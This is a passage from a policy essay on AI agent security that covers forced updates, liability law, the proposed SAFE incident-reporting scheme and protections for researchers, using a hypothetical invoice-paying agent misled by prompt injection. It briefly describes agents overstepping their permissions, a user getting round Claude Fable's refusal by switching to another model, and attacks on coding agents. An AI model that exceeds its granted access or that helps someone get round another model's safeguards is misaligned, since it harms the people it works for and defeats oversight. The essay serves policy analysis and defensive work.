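| Self-hosted agent | Nothing, unless the user has turned on an updater | Every copy whose owner does nothing |
| Downloaded model weights | Nothing | Every existing copy |

Vendors can already force updates on hosted agents, but not on self-hosted ones, where uptake is likely to be worst. OpenClaw's developers couldn't obey a statute ordering them to update every copy unless they first built in remote control. Remote control would create a new target for attackers and remove one of the reasons people host their own agents. Madhavapeddy similarly points out that open-source maintainers can't push fixes to users as Google does with Chrome.

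Open model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to update. A developer can publish a version that resists prompt injection better, but the old file keeps working on every computer that has it. If a forced update makes a hosted agent refuse useful work, some of its users will switch to an open model that nobody can update for them. Madhavapeddy made a similar switch when he asked Claude Fable to look for related flaws in his own code. Its safeguards blocked the request, so he turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which helped.

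### Making force less dangerous

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines its update crashed, it might have crashed only about 85,000. However, staged release leaves everyone outside the first group vulnerable for longer.

Suppose Tallyman has 10,000 copies, and its vendor can send a fix to 100 of them and wait a day before updating the rest. The fix has a one in 200 chance of containing a fault that would cost each customer €300, and the trial group would reveal the fault. Waiting therefore saves the other 9,900 customers an expected €14,850. If each unpatched copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of an attack that costs €5,000, waiting costs those customers an expected €4,950, so the vendor should wait. If criminals are already active and the chance is one in 1,000, the expected cost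 of waiting rises to €49,500, and the vendor should send the fix to everyone at once.

A short trial is good at catching crashes but may miss changes in a model's behaviour, as OpenAI's trials did. For a new model, the vendor should also run the agent on a fixed set of ordinary jobs, such as 1,000 old invoices, and compare the results with the previous model's.

Keeping security fixes separate from new features makes updates easier to accept. The Cyber Resilience Act requires this separation where technically feasible. It is feasible for an error like the one in Claude Code's folder check, but much less so for a retrained model, because training a model to resist planted instructions can also change how it writes, plans and uses tools. Lawmakers could therefore justify forcing a narrow harness repair more easily than a new model.

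Rollback worked for GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. An installed agent should keep its last working version on the user's machine so it can recover even if an update breaks its internet connection. Since that version still has the old vulnerability, it should start with the dangerous function switched off.

A forced update can also destroy evidence. When attackers were exploiting Citrix's NetScaler network devices in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching. Mascellino reports that he warned that patching alone might not remove the intruder. An agent should therefore save its logs and a copy of its memory before it installs a forced update.

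Vendors can guard against hijacked updates by requiring two people to approve each release and by replacing long-lived publishing keys with ones that expire within minutes. Both precautions would have made a single stolen key less useful to the person who attacked Cline. They matter more as updates become harder to refuse, because an attacker who controls a forced update channel reaches even cautious users.

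A vendor can force an update more slowly through expiry, by announcing that an unsafe version will stop working on a certain date. This gives customers time to test the replacement. Expiry can also apply to a single function. For example, an old copy of Tallyman could lose automatic payments after three days but continue matching invoices for another month. A customer who needed longer could request an extension, during which they would confirm every payment by hand.

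Expiry is easy to enforce for an installed agent that calls a model on the vendor's servers. The owner of a self-hosted agent can delete the expiry check from its code. The check would still stop copies that people have installed and forgotten, if the developers included it before the vulnerability appeared.

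## Legal mandate, liability or voluntary agreement

Most vendors could warn customers, repair their agents and retire unsafe versions without a law telling them to, and some already do. The argument for compelling the rest has four premises:

1. Vendors often gain by keeping quiet about a weakness.
2. Users and outsiders cannot see the risk, so the price of an agent does not reflect it.
3. Lawsuits and reputation do not correct this.
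4. The benefits of a legal duty exceed its costs.

The argument needs all four. If the fear of lawsuits already made vendors careful, for example, a mandate would add paperwork and little else.

### When silence pays

A vendor that publishes a vulnerability in its own product takes all the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and rivals. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Aonan Guan for reporting his attack on their coding agents, but none of them published an advisory.

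But disclosing a defect can also benefit a company. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned in 2000 that two customers could not turn off the gas on a small grill. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers and offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate. Buyers returned all but two of the grills, and the company won public praise.

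The offer that earned this praise was fairly cheap, at about $250,000 at most. Larger recalls can hurt a company much more. Spier cites a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that car and drug makers lost far more in share value after recalls than the recalls themselves cost. Rivals' shares fell as well. Other economists have criticised the study, but if it is roughly right, investors punish both companies that admit a problem and competitors that had nothing to do with it.

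Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, similarly argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes.

Concern for reputation also motivates companies only if the public eventually hears about the weakness. Companies are therefore most tempted to stay silent when outsiders are unlikely to find or publicise the problem. They are less tempted in a case like EchoLeak, which Microsoft disclosed once it had repaired Copilot for everyone.

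### A risk that buyers cannot price

Suppose Tallyman costs the bakery €30 a month and causes average monthly losses of €20, with €5 falling on the bakery and €15 on its suppliers and customers. A safer rival costs €40 and causes losses of €2, split equally between the bakery and the others. The total monthly cost, including everyone's losses, is €50 for Tallyman and €42 for the rival.

A bakery owner who knows nothing about the risk compares €30 with €40 and buys Tallyman. Full knowledge of the risk would change the comparison to €35 with €41, but the owner would still buy Tallyman because other people bear most of the losses.

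Large customers can protect themselves better. A bank can hire testers, negotiate contract terms and ask an insurer to price the risk. But even good testers can be misled, because a model that resists their attacks may fail against a stronger attacker. Nobody negotiates for outsiders such as a bakery's flour supplier, who may not know that the bakery uses an agent. Disclosure would help some buyers choose a safer product, but a duty to repair vulnerabilities would do more to address losses that fall on outsiders.

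### The American duty to warn

The main alternative to a mandate is to let injured people sue. In the United States, many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of state law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for staying silent after a sale if "a reasonable person in the seller's position would provide such a warning". Four conditions must hold:

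- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Spier reports that more than 30 states have adopted some version of this duty. Tallyman's vendor would seem to meet all four conditions once it knows about the forged invoices, because it can display a warning inside the product and the bakery can switch off automatic payments. A vendor that lets people download an agent anonymously could argue that it cannot identify them.

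The bakery would probably never sue, because it would first have to discover that Tallyman caused the loss, and €480 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If it did sue, a court might treat the stolen money as a purely financial loss. American product liability law usually leaves such losses to contracts, and the vendor probably wrote the contract.

Section 11 of the Restatement is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller voluntarily starts a recall and carries it out unreasonably. Bexis (2024), who writes from the manufacturers' side, lists decisions from across the country that reject any broader duty. New York's highest court rejected a broader duty in 2010 in a case about a lift truck, and the supreme courts of Kentucky and Kansas have reached the same conclusion.

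One of the Restatement's reasons against a general duty to recall is that manufacturers regularly make their products safer. If every improvement obliged them to recall older models, improving a product would become enormously expensive. This is a good reason not to make a manufacturer replace 50,000 forklifts, but it is weaker for software that the vendor can update over the internet.

The other main reason is that government agencies are better than juries at weighing the costs and benefits of a recall. The courts therefore leave the decision to regulators, but no American agency clearly has the power to order the recall of an AI agent the way NHTSA can order the recall of a car.

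The rule on voluntary recalls may also discourage vendors from starting them, because a vendor has no duty to recall a product but can be liable if it tries to and does it badly.

### Would stronger liability be enough?

Spier models a manufacturer that discovers how dangerous its product is only after selling it. Some customers value the product enough to keep using it despite the danger, and others would be better off stopping. The manufacturer can warn them or offer to buy the product back, but contacting them has a fixed cost.

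Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every injury whether or not it was careless. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to stop using the product unless somebody pays them to. If h is the expected harm per customer and G(p) is the share of customers who accept a price of p, the manufacturer chooses p to minimise

p × G(p) + h × (1 − G(p)).

The first part is the cost of the buybacks, and the second is the compensation for customers who keep the product.

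Suppose Tallyman has 1,000 customers who value it at amounts spread evenly from €0 to €1,000, and each can expect to lose €600 to forgers. The 600 customers who value it at less than €600 should stop using it. But the vendor spends least overall by offering customers €300 to stop using it, half the expected harm, and only 300 accept. A higher offer would persuade more customers, but the vendor would have to pay the higher amount to everyone who accepts.

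| Vendor's action | Customers who stop | Total benefit, before the cost of contacting them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | €0 |
| Buyback at €300 | 300 | €135,000 |
| Warning, after which customers bear their own losses | 600 | €180,000 |

The buyback saves the vendor only €90,000, because some of the benefit goes to customers who would have accepted less than €300. If contacting everyone costs €100,000, the vendor does nothing, even though the buyback would be worthwhile overall. Strict liability therefore produces too few buybacks at too low a price.

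A duty to warn does better in the model. The vendor is liable only if it fails to give a warning that is worth its cost. Once warned, customers bear their own losses, so those who value Tallyman at less than €600 stop using it. But a court would have to know the danger, the cost of the warning and how much customers value the product. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions" and suggests that strict liability may be a workable second best. A statute that required a warning whenever criminals were exploiting an agent would spare the court most of these calculations.

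The model leaves out harm to third parties and remote repair, both of which matter for agents. In the model, all the harm falls on the customer, so a warning that persuades the bakery to accept the risk would look like a success even if the flour supplier went unpaid. When a remote repair costs almost nothing per copy, strict liability gives the vendor a strong reason to make one, provided that victims can prove what happened.

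Spier also finds that when buyers cannot judge safety before they buy, a duty to warn may give manufacturers too little reason to build safe products, because they can escape liability later by issuing a warning. This problem applies closely to agents, since a buyer such as a bakery can hardly compare how well two products resist planted instructions.

Other economists have found that liability can discourage firms from withdrawing or recalling dangerous products. According to Spier, Ben-Shahar (2005) shows that withdrawing a product can look like an admission of guilt and attract lawsuits, so a manufacturer may keep selling a dangerous product for too long. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, finds that a firm may recall too seldom if its liability is the same whether or not it recalls. These results are theoretical, but both imply that liability alone can leave too many dangerous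 products in use.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon make suing easier. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

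The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. It cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce it by blaming the criminal who exploited the weakness. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, which could include ignoring an update.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the product became unsafe because it lacked necessary security updates within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a vendor could be liable for abandoning an installed agent. The vendor is liable if the missing update causes a kind of damage that the directive covers, but the directive does not require anyone to release an update.

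The directive covers some companies that the Cyber Resilience Act largely does not. It treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service. This seems to include the remote model that Tallyman uses. If a defect in the model makes Tallyman defective, the model's developer can be liable alongside Tallyman's vendor. The law firm Wolf Theiss notes in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) that Austria's draft law also covers software that customers use through the cloud.

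The range of damage covered is much narrower. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The bakery, a company, pays a forged invoice | No |
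| A home user's agent pays a forged bill | Probably not, since the loss is purely financial |
| An agent leaks a home user's password | Probably not, unless the leak leads to damage on the list |
| A misled agent deletes a home user's family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |

Stolen money and leaked secrets, the most typical harms from agents, therefore fall mostly outside the EU's main no-fault liability law. Victims may still have claims under contracts, data protection law or national negligence rules, but these can be harder to prove.

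Proving that the agent was defective may also be difficult. Courts have yet to decide how much resistance to prompt injection people are entitled to expect when no vendor offers complete protection. The directive helps claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It also requires courts to presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A mandate would make lawsuits easier to win, because a victim could point to the specific duty the vendor had breached.

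Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. The law firm Wolf Theiss reports that Croatia adopted its law in June. Austria published a draft only on 23 October and had not sent a bill to parliament when Wolf Theiss last updated its entry. Bulgaria had not sent its draft to parliament by 27 November, although the draft would apply retroactively to products sold from the deadline. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found that national drafts already differed on the disclosure of evidence, compensation for non-material harm, and the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

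### What the SAFE proposal would require

Companies could also agree on duties among themselves. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on those three companies' models.

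According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records needed to work out what happened.

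| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the remedy |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive and is more specific than the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets no fixed deadline for telling users. The draft also says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company could not withhold a report on the grounds that its model had treated the situation as a simulation.

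SAFE seems to be aimed more at runaway agents than at deceived ones. When Tallyman pays a forged invoice, it uses a bank connection that the bakery gave it, and it can do so without leaking confidential information. None of the three main reporting triggers clearly covers such a payment, although a broad reading of "near miss" might.

Reports of near misses are still one of SAFE's main attractions. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will be the most valuable reports, because nobody normally publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. He is right that when a model uses access it should not have had, the behaviour may never receive a CVE record. His claim that there is no patch to issue in such cases is too strong, because a vendor can often repair the harness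 or remove the access.

The proposal's weakest part is its lack of a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that report. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that regulators and victims would keep their legal rights, so a lawyer suing a company could demand the records it had preserved for SAFE. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that information sharing depends heavily on trust. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but agreeing with a draft is easier than handing over evidence of a serious mistake. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a request for comments, so members have no working exchange to report to yet.

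### Why pilots report their mistakes

Nvidia says it modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

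The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the identifying details and returns a receipt. If the FAA later discovers the violation, the pilot can produce the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. TinyFish attributes the system's more than one million reports to this protection, NASA's custody of the data and the removal of names. It also says that nobody's identity has ever leaked.

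SAFE could copy the independent custodian and the removal of names, but a pilot worries mainly about losing a licence, while a software vendor worries about lawsuits, which an industry group cannot forbid. Only a law could stop claimants from using a SAFE report in court. That law could leave the underlying logs available so that victims would not lose their evidence. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already does something similar for repairs and recalls, which claimants generally cannot use to prove that the original product was defective.

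The voluntary aviation system also supplements compulsory reporting. Aircraft operators must by law notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, while the voluntary system collects reports of mistakes that did not lead to accidents. The aviation example therefore supports combining the two approaches more than relying on voluntary reports alone.

### What a mandate would cost

Complying with a legal duty takes staff time, which burdens small vendors most. Suppose Tallyman's vendor handles six reportable weaknesses a year and each takes 40 hours of work at €80 an hour. The annual cost is €19,200, or 6.4% of revenue for a start-up that earns €300,000. If each successful attack steals €5,000, preventing four attacks a year would save more than the duty costs, but the start-up bears that cost while its customers get most of the benefit.

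The EU has eased some of this burden. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. A small company that makes a software component can also have its buyer agree not to pass the cost of compensation back to it. Exempting small vendors from every duty would go too far, because three people can run an agent with access to thousands of bank accounts. The number of users and what the agent can reach are better measures of danger than the number of employees.

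Too many reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had led to 530 serious vulnerabilities being reported to software maintainers, who had patched only 75 by 22 May 2026. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A law requiring volunteers to answer every report within days would make the overload worse.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can produce information that is not very useful. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents, and warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that a company that takes part in reporting and learns from it has evidence that it acted reasonably. Her argument holds for a company that reported a weakness and repaired it,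 but one that reported a weakness and then did nothing would have documented its own negligence.

The most serious drawback of a disclosure mandate is that a vendor can avoid having anything to disclose by not testing for vulnerabilities. Suppose a security test costs €15,000 and has a 40% chance of finding a weakness that would otherwise cost the vendor €150,000. The test saves an expected €60,000, so the vendor runs it. Now suppose the law requires the vendor to disclose any weakness it finds, and disclosure costs it €120,000 in lost sales. The test then saves an expected €12,000 (40% of €30,000), which is less than its price, so the vendor skips it.

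### Protecting the people who look

Outside researchers can restore the vendor's incentive to test, because they may find the weakness anyway and the vendor would then face the cost of disclosure. If they find it too late to prevent the €150,000 loss, testing in this example becomes worthwhile again when they would find more than about 6% of the weaknesses that the vendor ignores.

Researchers need to know that they won't be sued or prosecuted. A programmer can test an installed agent's harness on their own computer, but testing a hosted agent means attacking the vendor's servers, which may be a crime without permission. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) says its contributors argued for legal protection for good-faith AI research before they built a reporting system.

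Existing protection for researchers is incomplete. *Policy Pulse* notes that the bug bounty company HackerOne offers a standard safe harbour for AI research, but this binds only the companies that adopt it. In the United States, researchers also rely on an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks, which the Copyright Office reviews every three years. The current review will decide whether the exemption continues from 2027 to 2030.

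Legal protection for security researchers can be almost useless if it is badly drafted. A proposed British defence would reportedly cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals. Campaigners want a test based on what the researcher did, including whether the work was competent and proportionate and whether its benefits outweighed the harm. That test would suit AI agents better, because many of the people who find weaknesses in them are ordinary programmers. It could still exclude anyone who copied customers' data or demanded money for silence.

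### What Washington has proposed

The US government has so far preferred cooperation to compulsion. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury and other agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check them and help distribute patches, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

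This could help with ordinary coding errors in a harness. It is less suited to prompt injection, which has no complete patch to distribute. *Policy Pulse* also criticises the order for not specifying how vulnerabilities that AI models discover should reach defenders.

Another part of the order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and contains no exception for good-faith research. Prosecutors still have discretion, but a researcher who tests a hosted agent with an AI tool might reasonably feel less safe from prosecution than before.

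The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Ten days after signing the order, the same administration forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so it was willing to compel a developer when it saw an emergency.

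Proposals for new federal duties mostly concern AI models themselves or much larger disasters. The Congressional Research Service names a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft bill on transparency and security testing for the most advanced ones. The Future Society wants a national incident database, with mandatory reporting of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Reporting near misses and operational failures would remain voluntary.

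Under that plan, Tallyman's vendor could choose whether to report the forged invoices. The clearinghouse might help the vendor obtain a patch, but the executive order would not require the vendor to install it or tell the bakery.
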